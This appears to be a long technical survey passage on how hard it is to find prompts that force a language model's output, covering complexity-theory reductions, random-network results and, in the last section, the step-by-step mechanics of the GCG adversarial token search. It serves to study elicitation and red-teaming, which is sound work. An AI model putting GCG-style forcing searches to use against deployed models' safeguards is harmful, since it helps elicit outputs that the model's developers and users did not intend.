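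Rounding after every step doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a one-dimensional vocabulary has tokens at 0 and 1, the best token is 1, and each gradient step moves the prompt by 0.1. A search that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, rounds back to 0 and never reaches 1.

The PEZ algorithm, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, gets around this by keeping an unrounded copy of the prompt. At each step, it

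- rounds the copy to the nearest tokens
- computes the gradient at the rounded prompt
- uses that gradient to update the unrounded copy.

In the example, the copy moves to 0.1, then 0.2, while the rounded prompt stays at 0. At 0.6 the copy rounds to 1, and the search has changed tokens. Wen and colleagues borrowed the method from the training of networks whose weights can take only a few values. PEZ measures the loss only at real tokens, so the final rounding does not change the loss. But a gradient describes small movements and the next token may be far away, so PEZ can still miss a prompt that exists.

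Wen and colleagues used PEZ to search for eight-token prompts that the image-matching model CLIP rated as close to a picture, then gave those prompts to the image generator Stable Diffusion. On one set of pictures, the similarity between the original and generated images averaged 0.70 with PEZ and 0.41 with soft prompts of the same length. Soft prompts also did worse on the other three sets, even though the generator used the same text encoder as CLIP. Soft prompts can take more values than text can, which probably allowed the search to raise CLIP's score in ways that had nothing to do with the picture. A soft prompt's result is therefore not always an upper bound on what words can achieve when the goal differs from the score used in the search.

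### Which internal states prompts can reach

Researchers can also intervene deeper in the network with activation steering. They add a fixed vector to a model's internal state at each token, for example to make it answer in German. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether any prompt could produce the same state without steering.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, for almost all model weights, no prompt naturally produces exactly the same internal state as a steered prompt. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered state of one and the natural state of the other is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case. Because the prompts can be listed one by one, the set of weights that give an exact match for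 at least one pair of prompts also has no volume. The argument extends that of *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which shows that two different prompts almost never lead to the same internal state.

Mishra and colleagues then tested three models with up to about a billion weights, using 20 prompts. They tried every token at each position to see which one reproduced a given state. This recovered the original prompt from every natural state but failed at the first token for every steered one. The closest tokens usually made up the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply. The steered states were far from the state that any candidate token produced, so the failures were not due to tiny differences. However, the search considered only prompts of the same length as the original.

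Mishra and colleagues conclude that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt," which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. A finite set of points will miss almost any vector chosen from a continuous space, but many different internal states lead to the same text. They leave near-matches to future work. In one of their experiments, longer prompts produced the same kind of reply as steering while moving the internal states farther from the steered ones.

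In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) used pairs of German and English texts to build a steering vector for answering in German. Akar then adapted GCG to find a string of tokens that brought the model's internal states close to the steered ones at four layers. The string made models answer in German almost as reliably as the vector did. This shows that a hard prompt can reproduce the effect of steering without matching the steered state exactly. It does not uncover a new ability, because a plain request for German would also have worked.

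## How hard is the search in the worst case?

Trying every possible prompt is too slow unless the prompts are very short. Yu and colleagues prove that no method is fast for every model unless P equals NP. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

The inputs to their decision problem are a model, a set of queries with their right answers, a loss threshold α and a length limit. The task is to decide whether some prompt within the length limit, placed before every query, brings the average loss down to α or less. The loss of an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With one query and α = ln 2, for example, the model must give the answer a probability of at least one half. The length limit is c·nᵈ tokens, where n is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants.

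Yu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even with a single query and answer. It is also NP-complete under greedy decoding, where the model must produce the exact answer. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is at least as hard.

### A formula inside a model

The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause names three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false", and holds if at least one of them does. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause hold. The reduction quickly turns any formula into a model and a target answer for which an eliciting prompt exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether eliciting prompts exist would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

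A small example uses two clauses:

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃).

Suppose the allowed prompts consist of three tokens, each T or F, which give the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ in order. The model should reply "yes" if both clauses hold and "no" otherwise. With T as 1 and F as 0, the first clause fails only for 0, 1, 0 and the second only for 1, 0, 0. Two units in a feed-forward layer can detect these failures:

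v₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

v₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

Each unit outputs 1 if its clause fails and 0 if the clause holds. An attention layer gathers the three values at the last position, and the output layer gives "yes" a score of 1/2 − v₁ − v₂ and "no" a score of 0. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs "yes" for six of the eight prompts and "no" for FTF and TFF.

A tester would find one of the six almost at once. But each new variable doubles the number of prompts, while each new clause adds only one unit to the model. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ prompts, and a model with a few thousand units can encode a formula with that many variables. Each clause on three different variables rules out an eighth of all prompts, though other clauses may rule out some of the same ones. Eight clauses on the same three variables can rule out every prompt. White-box access doesn't make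 the problem easy, because a tester who reads the clauses off the weights still has to solve the formula.

Yu and colleagues use a different encoding, in which the order of tokens in the prompt does not matter. Their model's vocabulary has one token for each of the N variables and M clauses. A variable counts as true if its token makes up at least 1/N of the text, and as false if its share is at most 1/(N + M + 2). A single attention layer computes these shares by averaging the token vectors. To write a solution as a prompt, the tester repeats each true variable's token 3M times and leaves out the tokens of the false variables.

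The query is the first clause's token, and the target answer is the remaining clauses' tokens in order. After each clause's token, the model gives the next token a high score only if the prompt makes that clause hold. After the last clause, the next token is the stop signal. The model therefore writes the whole answer and stops only if every clause holds. If a clause fails, the correct next token doesn't have the top score, and the loss rises above ln 2. The encoding leaves out the cases where the variables are all true or all false, but anyone can check those two directly.

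### From yes-or-no answers to a prompt

The theorem concerns the decision problem, but a tester with a fast method for deciding could also use it to find a prompt. The tester would build the prompt token by token, checking at each step whether any eliciting prompt begins with the tokens chosen so far. In the example with two clauses, the answer is yes for T and yes for TF, but no for TFF, so the remaining prompt, TFT, must work. The tester has found it without running the model.

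Each of these questions is a smaller 3-SAT problem. Setting x₁ to true satisfies the first clause and reduces the second to (x₂ or x₃). Setting x₂ to false then means x₃ must be true.

For prompts of L tokens, the method needs at most L × |V| questions, where |V| is the vocabulary size. It needs far fewer if the tester can ask about groups of tokens, for example whether the next token can come from the first half of the vocabulary. Halving the group each time identifies one token among 32,000 in 15 questions, so a 20-token prompt takes 300 questions instead of up to 640,000.

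Each question about whether an eliciting prompt with a given beginning exists is in NP, because such a prompt proves that the answer is yes. Since the prompt problem is NP-complete, a tester can translate each of these questions into one about whether any eliciting prompt exists, though usually for a different model. A fast way to decide whether a prompt exists for any model would therefore give a fast way to find one for any model. A method that works for only one model might not help, because it may fail on the translated questions.

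### Whether P equals NP

Nobody has settled whether P equals NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that the question has been open since 1971 and that most researchers believe the two classes differ. On November 24, 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his estimate of the probability that they differ from 95% to 96%. He did so because Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic counterpart, Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different. Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, still treated a solution to P versus NP as hypothetical.

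The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows like 2 raised to some fixed multiple of n, the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it within a day of each other in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. This can still be much slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't show that P equals NP.

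The refutation has no practical effect on searches. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Converting a prompt problem into a 3-SAT formula also adds variables for the steps of the model's computation. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula for a 20-token prompt would need hundreds of billions of variables, although the prompt contains only about 300 bits. But the exponential time hypothesis can no longer support the claim that prompt search takes exponential time in the worst case.

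### When a prompt is certain to exist

If a theorem guarantees that an eliciting prompt exists, deciding whether there is one is trivial, but finding it can still be hard. RSA-2048, for example, is known to have a nontrivial factor, but that doesn't settle whether such a factor begins with any particular digits. A tester who could get answers to questions of that kind could find a factor digit by digit with at most 3,090 of them, ten for each of 309 digits. Answering them is as hard as factoring, since fast answers would produce a factor.

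Factoring is probably easier than the hardest problems in NP, so NP-completeness probably doesn't explain why it is hard. When no factor of a number begins with certain digits, the complete list of the number's prime factors is a short proof of that. If factoring were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short proofs for its no answers. There would then always be a short proof that a 3-SAT formula has no solution, which most computer scientists doubt. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that the RSA-2048 prompt is hard to find.

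### Continuous inputs

Researchers in formal verification try to prove that no input makes a network produce a forbidden output, so for them an eliciting input is a counterexample.

For feed-forward networks made of ReLU units, such as v₁ and v₂ above, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete even when the inputs are continuous. One change to the two-clause example shows why. If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, a value such as 0.5 stands for neither true nor false. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If we subtract it from the "yes" score once for each variable, the score reaches 1/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Deciding whether the score can reach 1/2 is then the same as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

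The problem is also in NP. Once someone specifies which ReLU units are active, the network becomes a linear function, and a polynomial-time method can check whether a suitable input exists. Continuous inputs do not remove the worst-case difficulty, even though gradient descent often finds soft prompts easily.

### Prompt length and numerical precision

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) and *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examine the problem for transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text can be NP-complete, much harder, or impossible for any algorithm, depending on how long the text can be and how precise the arithmetic is.

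| Input length | Type of transformer | Difficulty of deciding whether any input works | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, with the limit written as a tally | General | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Limited, with the limit written in digits | General | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
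| Unlimited | Fixed precision, repeating position codes | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Fixed precision, attention to the latest match | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. To prove undecidability, Sälzer and colleagues use tiles with rules about which ones can be neighbors. The input lists a triangle of tiles row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The transformer works out each tile's row and column from its position in the input. It accepts the input if all neighboring tiles follow the rules and the first and last tiles are the required ones. The rows can represent successive states of a computer's memory. An accepted input therefore exists exactly when a certain program eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide for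 every program whether it stops.

With a length limit, an algorithm can try every input, so the problem becomes decidable. Its complexity class depends on how the limit is written, because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the problem's description. One million takes a million marks as a tally but only seven digits in ordinary notation. The search takes the same amount of work either way, but it counts as exponentially harder when measured against the seven digits.

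NEXPTIME contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

Fixed precision can also make the problem decidable when the input length is unlimited. If every number has b bits, the transformer can distinguish only 2ᵇ values. If its position codes also repeat after a fixed number of tokens, any very long accepted input contains a stretch that can be deleted without changing the result. Sälzer and colleagues use this to show that if the transformer accepts any input, it accepts one of at most exponential length. With arbitrary position codes, the problem is still decidable but at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

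Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers in which each attention head copies information from exactly one position. Some of these heads attend only to earlier positions, as in a language model, and copy from the latest one when several match equally well. Such heads are enough to build a counter. In one example, the input has to list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a separator after each. At every separator, the transformer attends to the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted input has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20-bit numbers, the shortest accepted input has more than 23 million symbols.

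With many such lists in a row, the transformer can compare each letter with the letter in the same place in the previous list by looking for the latest earlier block with the same number. The letters can then act as the digits of a second, much larger counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues build transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, so an eliciting input provably exists but is too long for anyone to write down.

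The general problem for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. If the heads attend only to earlier positions, and always to the earliest match instead of the latest, its complexity drops to NEXPTIME.

Both studies rely on hard attention, which gives weight only to the best-matching positions. Language models use softmax attention, which gives some weight to every position they can attend to. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their hardness results hold for softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a later proof by Sälzer and others that the problem is undecidable for softmax transformers with no upper limit on precision. The hardness proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues doesn't directly cover softmax transformers with fixed precision.

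In practice, language models accept inputs only up to a maximum length, so a tester looking for a short prompt faces the NP-complete version at worst. The harder classes apply to guarantees that cover inputs of every length.

### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare tools for verifying feed-forward networks at an annual competition. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress on these tools but describe transformers as "largely out of reach".

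Sälzer and colleagues point out that none of the methods they surveyed for verifying transformers is complete. A complete method always finds a proof if the property being checked is true. An incomplete one may, for example, calculate a range that contains every possible output for a set of inputs. If the forbidden output lies outside that range, none of those inputs can produce it, but if it lies inside, the result is inconclusive, because the range may also include outputs that none of the inputs can produce.

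Another approach is to replace the transformer with a short program that is easier to analyze. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP, a small programming language that can express many of the tasks transformers learn. A C-RASP program reads a text from left to right and keeps counts. To recognize balanced brackets, for example, it counts opening and closing brackets, and accepts the text if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end.

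Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software in embedded devices. They then use an existing tool, Kind 2, to try to prove that a property holds at every position of every input. One possible property is that the text so far is balanced whenever it contains exactly three closing brackets, to which the input "]]]" is a counterexample. Kind 2 can also check whether two programs accept the same texts or whether a program accepts any text at all.

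On benchmarks from earlier research, learning a program from examples and verifying it together took at most 300 seconds. But the general problem is undecidable for C-RASP too, so no verifier can settle every case. A proof about the program doesn't automatically apply to a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations from transformers to such programs work only for certain idealized models. Their method instead learns a program from examples, and that program may differ from a transformer on other inputs.

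### Why the theorems do not rate a trained model

In all these theorems, the model is part of the input. Yu and colleagues build a new transformer for each formula, with a vocabulary and weights that depend on the formula. A method that fails on some of these constructed models may still work well on every model trained so far.

Deciding whether a prompt exists for one model, one target and one length limit is a single problem instance, like factoring one particular number, so it has no worst-case difficulty of its own. Yu and colleagues state their greedy-decoding result "for any transformer", but their proof does not show that the search is hard for each transformer separately.

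Even a single model can produce a hard family of search problems if the query varies. Suppose a model could check proposed solutions to 3-SAT formulas of any length without error. If the query contained the formula and the allowed prompts were lists of true and false values, finding a prompt that made the model reply "correct" would mean solving the formula. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, because they have limited context and make mistakes. But if a model checked long formulas reliably, there could still be search problems that no known method solves quickly.

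Yu and colleagues add that their hardness result for optimization applies to finding the best possible prompt, whereas gradient-based methods usually find only a local optimum. A tester often needs only one prompt that works, and the theorem does not rule out a method that finds one for most models and sometimes fails.

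## Why can a search that is hard in the worst case be easy for most networks?

If P and NP differ, every fast search method fails on some networks, but those networks may be rare. A theorist who claims that a search is easy for most networks first has to say how the networks are chosen.

### What an average-case statement needs

Average-case difficulty depends on a probability distribution over problem instances of each size. A search is easy on average if some polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 as the instances grow. It is hard on average if solutions usually exist but every polynomial-time algorithm's chance of finding one approaches 0. An instance of prompt search consists of a network, a target and a set of allowed inputs, so the distribution has to cover all three.

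Whether a search is usually easy can depend on how the instances are chosen. About 73% of large random whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so finding a factor is usually easy. Products of two large random primes, the kind cryptographers use, are far harder to factor.

Theorists mostly study networks with independent random weights because they can calculate how such networks behave. A trained language model's weights depend on one another and on the training text, and testers don't pick their targets at random. Theorems about random networks therefore show what is possible, but not how hard any real model is to search.

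### Inverting a random network layer by layer

In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) study networks that turn a short list of numbers, called the code, into a longer list, such as the pixels of an image. The task is to find a code that produces a given output. They prove that deciding whether such a code exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four layers. Their proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in the network, much as in the two-clause example.

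*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) went further and derived an exponential lower bound on the running time from the strong exponential time hypothesis. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so the refutation of the ordinary one in October 2026 removed the basis for the bound, but the NP-completeness result still holds.

The problem becomes easy if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. Suppose the last layer computes max(0, w·z) for each of its weight vectors w, where z is a list of k unknown numbers from the previous layer. A positive output equals w·z, so it gives the searcher one linear equation for z. An output of zero shows only that w·z is not positive. Each output is positive with probability one half, so 2.1k outputs give about 1.05k equations for k unknowns. These random equations almost surely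 determine z, and the searcher can solve them by Gaussian elimination. The searcher then repeats the process on each earlier layer until reaching the code. For k = 1,000, a layer gives enough equations about 99% of the time, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as k grows.

In the worst case, the searcher doesn't know which hidden units are active and may have to try exponentially many combinations. In the random network, the searcher can tell from each layer's output which of its units are active, because each layer is wider than the one before and the output contains more numbers than the code. A short target text gives a searcher far less information about a language model's internal state.

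Inversion can also work when the weights are not random. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) gives a method for this case and proves that it works under certain explicit conditions.

Lei and colleagues also compared their method with gradient descent on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs. Gradient descent failed completely once the code had 60 or more numbers, while their method recovered every code of up to about 109 numbers. A tester who had tried only gradient descent could have wrongly concluded that the larger problems were hard.

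### Flipping a network's answer with one gradient step

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) search for a small change to an input that reverses a network's yes-or-no answer. Their network has d inputs and k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼψ(wⱼ·x).

The sum runs over the hidden units. The weight vectors wⱼ are random and have length about 1, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is a fixed function such as a ReLU. The input x has length √d, and the network's answer is the sign of f(x).

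Three quantities explain why the search is easy:

- The value f(x) is usually of ordinary size, such as 1 or −0.5, because the random signs largely cancel and the division by √k sets the scale.
- The gradient also has a length of around 1, however large d is.
- For smooth ψ, moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by only about r/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

Suppose d is 10,000, so that x has length 100, and both f(x) and the length of the gradient are 1. A step of length 2 against the gradient should lower f(x) from 1 to about −1. The gradient changes by about 2% over that distance, so the prediction is accurate. Moving the input by just 2% of its length therefore flips the answer.

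Bubeck and colleagues prove this for smooth ψ as long as k is less than exponential in d. For ReLU networks, they also need k to be somewhat larger than d. Daniely and Schacham had earlier covered ReLU networks with far fewer hidden units than inputs, but used many gradient steps. Widths close to d and exponentially large widths remained open. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result to a wider range of functions ψ.

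Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can make networks fairly robust to a single gradient step, though attacks with several steps still succeed. Their theorem assumes the input can vary continuously, whereas a prompt can change only by whole tokens.

### A random layer with a discrete input

The symmetric binary perceptron requires a discrete input. Its instances consist of m random vectors g₁, …, g_m, each with n independent standard normal entries. The task is to find a list x of n signs, each +1 or −1, such that

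|gᵢ·x| ≤ κ√n for every i.

This can be read as a search for an input to a random one-layer network. Each of the m units computes gᵢ·x/√n, and the target is met when all m results lie between −κ and κ. The signs in x correspond to tokens from a vocabulary of two. The ratio α = m/n, called the constraint density, measures how hard the target is to meet.

A short calculation shows when solutions should exist. For any fixed x, the quantity gᵢ·x/√n is a standard normal variable Z, so x meets one constraint with probability p = P(|Z| ≤ κ). The vectors are independent, so x meets all m constraints with probability pᵐ. There are 2ⁿ candidates, so the expected number of solutions is

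2ⁿ · pᵐ = exp(n · (log 2 + α log p)).

This number grows exponentially with n if α is below log 2 / (−log p) and shrinks to zero if α is above it. For κ = 1, p is 0.683 and the threshold is 0.693/0.382, or about 1.82.

Above the threshold, the calculation proves that a solution is unlikely to exist, because the probability of having at least one solution cannot exceed the expected number. Below the threshold, the calculation is not enough to prove that a solution is likely, since a few instances with huge numbers of solutions could account for the average. Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe, Li and Sly, proved in 2021 that solutions exist below the threshold with probability approaching 1.

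### How far known algorithms get

*Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues, 2022) compares this threshold with what algorithms achieve. Its benchmark is an online algorithm by Bansal and Spencer, which at step k reads the kth entry of every gᵢ and fixes the kth sign before reading the next entries. The algorithm keeps a running total for each constraint and tends to pick the sign that moves the largest totals back toward zero. Each sign affects all m totals, so the algorithm has less control over each total when there are more constraints.

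In *The Mean-Field Limit of Online Stochastic Vector Balancing*, Fiedler, Jackson and colleagues (2026) determine exactly how much online algorithms can achieve when the entries are normally distributed. As n grows, each total behaves like a random walk that the algorithm can nudge, with a fixed limit on the average squared nudge. When m equals n, they show that the smallest κ an online algorithm can reach lies between 1.09 and 1.97. In *Exact Universality of Online Discrepancy*, Jo and Lee (2026) prove that online algorithms have a sharp density threshold at every κ, which is the same for all distributions of the entries with mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment.

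These results imply that the online threshold for κ = 1 lies between about 0.26 and 0.83. The lower figure is 1/1.97², and the upper one follows from the entropy argument behind the bound of 1.09. At density α, nudges of the permitted size can keep every total in range only if p is at least exp(−1/(πα)), so the density cannot exceed 1/(−π log p). For every κ, this limit is 46% of the existence threshold. In 2022, Gamarnik and colleagues could rule out online algorithms at κ = 1 only for densities of 1.77 and above.

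An online algorithm still does far better than guessing. With 1,000 signs and 250 constraints, a random x is a solution with probability 10⁻⁴¹, but online algorithms succeed at this ratio of constraints to signs when n is large.

The gap widens as κ shrinks. The existence threshold falls slowly, roughly as 1/log₂(1/κ), while the online threshold falls in proportion to κ². For κ = 0.01, solutions exist with up to about 143,000 constraints per million signs, but online algorithms stop working between 26 and 84 per million. *Online Discrepancy for Sub-Exponential Product Distributions via Regularization* (2026) gives a deterministic polynomial-time online algorithm that reaches densities of order κ² when the entries are normal.

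### The overlap gap property

Efficient algorithms can find solutions of the symmetric perceptron at low densities, even though almost all of its solutions are isolated. At every positive density, almost every solution differs from all others in a constant fraction of its signs, so a search cannot move from one to the next in small steps. Isolation alone therefore doesn't make the search hard, although it was an early explanation for the difficulty. Gamarnik's survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) calls the perceptron a curious case for this reason.

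Researchers then suggested that the successful algorithms find rare, large clusters of neighboring solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly proved in 2021 that such clusters exist, and that an efficient algorithm finds one when κ is small and the density is of order κ¹⁰. But as Gamarnik and colleagues point out, Abbe, Li and Sly also proved that large clusters exist at every density below the existence threshold, so their presence doesn't explain why known algorithms fail at high densities.

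Gamarnik and colleagues look instead at the distances between solutions. The overlap of two sign lists is the fraction of positions where they agree minus the fraction where they differ, so it is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they differ in half their positions. A problem has the overlap gap property if no two solutions have an overlap within a certain intermediate range.

Counting pairs of solutions shows how a gap arises in the distances between them. With κ = 1, 1,000 signs and 1,750 constraints, the expected number of solutions is about 80 billion. About 2¹⁰⁷⁸ pairs of sign lists differ in exactly ten positions. Both members of such a pair meet a given constraint with probability 0.644, and all 1,750 with probability about 2⁻¹¹¹¹. The expected number of pairs of solutions that differ in exactly ten positions is therefore less than one billionth. As n grows at this density, the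 same calculation rules out all pairs of solutions that differ in between 1% and 7% of their positions.

The gap rules out stable algorithms, those whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. Suppose a stable algorithm could solve most instances. We run it on one random instance, then gradually blend that instance into a second, independent one, running the algorithm again at each stage. The solution starts out identical to the original and ends up differing from it in at least a third of its positions, because at this density the two independent instances have no solutions closer together than that. The algorithm is stable, so the difference grows in small steps and must at some stage fall between 1% and 7%. But the gap also applies to solutions of different blends, so no two solutions differ by that amount, and the algorithm must have failed at least once.

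At κ = 1, Gamarnik and colleagues prove that pairs of solutions have a gap from density 1.71 upward. For groups of three solutions with nearly equal pairwise distances, the gap starts at 1.667. For small κ, they use larger groups to prove that stable algorithms fail at densities above 10κ² log₂(1/κ). Known algorithms reach densities of order κ², which is close to this bound. The proof applies to stable algorithms regardless of how long they run.

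According to *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026), researchers have used versions of the overlap gap property to rule out several kinds of algorithms on random problems:

- local algorithms, which decide each part of the answer from nearby data
- algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the input
- approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates estimates for all the variables
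- Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input
- online algorithms, through related geometric arguments.

An overlap gap doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm. Gaussian elimination, for example, can solve random systems of linear equations that have an overlap gap. Gamarnik and colleagues conjecture that, for the perceptron with small κ, the gap for ever larger groups of solutions marks the limit of all polynomial-time algorithms.

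Stronger evidence comes from cryptography. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves nearly matching limits for every polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that it is hard in the worst case to find even approximately the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The proof converts worst-case hardness of one problem into average-case hardness of another, which NP-completeness alone doesn't usually allow.

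### New algorithms in 2026

In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) determine exactly how well Lipschitz algorithms, which include many gradient-based methods, can optimize a broad family of perceptron scores. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) shows that online algorithms cannot find isolated solutions, which make up nearly all solutions. The number of solutions is therefore a poor guide to how easily an online algorithm will find one.

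*State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (Zhang and Li, 2026) presents a method that seems to get past some of these limits. The paper studies the one-sided perceptron, in which every gᵢ·x must be at least zero. Solutions exist up to a density of about 0.833. The best proven guarantee for an efficient algorithm was about 0.327, and no online algorithm can succeed above 0.367.

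Zhang and Li let each entry of x take any value from −1 to 1, which turns the search into a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Their algorithm picks a random direction and moves as far along it as the constraints allow. It freezes the many entries that end up at exactly −1 or 1, then repeats the process with the others. The constraints start out stricter than the problem requires, and the algorithm relaxes them a little each round. After a fixed number of rounds, a separate procedure rounds the remaining entries to −1 or 1.

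They derive equations that predict the outcome of each round. Solving these numerically indicates that the algorithm succeeds at density 0.60, but this is not yet a proof. The limits for online algorithms don't apply to this method, because it reads every constraint before fixing any sign. The limits for Lipschitz algorithms don't apply either, because a tiny change in the constraints can make the best point jump. Message-passing methods have found solutions in experiments at densities up to about 0.74, but there is no proof that they work in general either.

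## How does gradient-guided token search work, and what does it cost?

Nobody has proved how well any method searches for prompts in a trained language model. Testers with white-box access mostly rely on heuristics that combine gradients with trial and error. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts from an arbitrary prompt and swaps one token at a time. It uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try, then runs the model to find which of them works best.

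### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose the target is "The teapot is on the roof", which the tokenizer splits into seven tokens t₁, …, t₇. The tester wants a 20-token prompt that leads to this sentence without containing it. The search tries to minimize the token-forcing loss

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model continues the prompt x with exactly the target. If each of the seven target tokens has a probability of one half, the loss is 7 × ln 2, or about 4.9. Once the loss falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, the whole target has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding produces it. The tester can get all seven probabilities from one forward pass (one run of the model) by feeding in the prompt and target together and reading off the model's prediction at each position.

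With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token in a 20-token prompt. Testing them all at every step would take too much compute. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which instead estimates the effect of every swap from a single gradient.

*ADAPT* (2026), which presents a method for finding text that activates a chosen feature inside a model, explains why such a gradient exists. Looking up a token's embedding has no gradient, but multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector gives the same result and does have one. A one-hot vector is a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in the token's place and zeros everywhere else. A backward pass, which computes gradients, can therefore measure how the loss would respond to a small increase in each number.

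Let h be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. If the current token has embedding w_a and a possible replacement has embedding w_b, the swap changes the loss by approximately

(w_b − w_a) · h.

For example, suppose w_a is (1, 0) and h is (0.5, −1). The estimated change is −1.5 for a token at (0, 1) and −0.5 for a token at (2, 1), so the token at (0, 1) looks like the better replacement. The entry for token b in the one-hot gradient is w_b · h. The term w_a · h is the same for every replacement, so the tokens with the lowest entries are the most promising.

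### One step of GCG

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step works as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current prompt to get 32,000 gradient entries for each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the k = 256 tokens with the lowest entries. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw B = 512 of these swaps at random and apply each one to a separate copy of the prompt.
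4. Run the model on all 512 copies to get their exact losses.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new prompt.

Zou and colleagues repeat this 500 times. In their version, step 5 replaces the current prompt even if all 512 copies have a higher loss. This may help the search leave a dead end, but because the loss can go up, testers should keep the best prompt from the whole run and not just the last one.

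GCG needs the exact losses because the estimates can be badly wrong. As with PEZ, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to a token's embedding, but a swap replaces it with another token's embedding.

In the two-dimensional example, a forward pass might show that the loss rises by 0.3 with the token at (0, 1) and falls by 0.4 with the token at (2, 1). A search based on the estimates alone would make the prompt worse, whereas GCG would choose the token at (2, 1).

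The estimates are still useful as long as good swaps are more common on the shortlist than elsewhere. Suppose one swap in 10,000 lowers the loss. A random sample of 512 swaps then has about a 5% chance of including one. If one in 100 swaps on the shortlist lowers the loss, a random sample of 512 from the shortlist has over a 99% chance.

### From HotFlip to GCG

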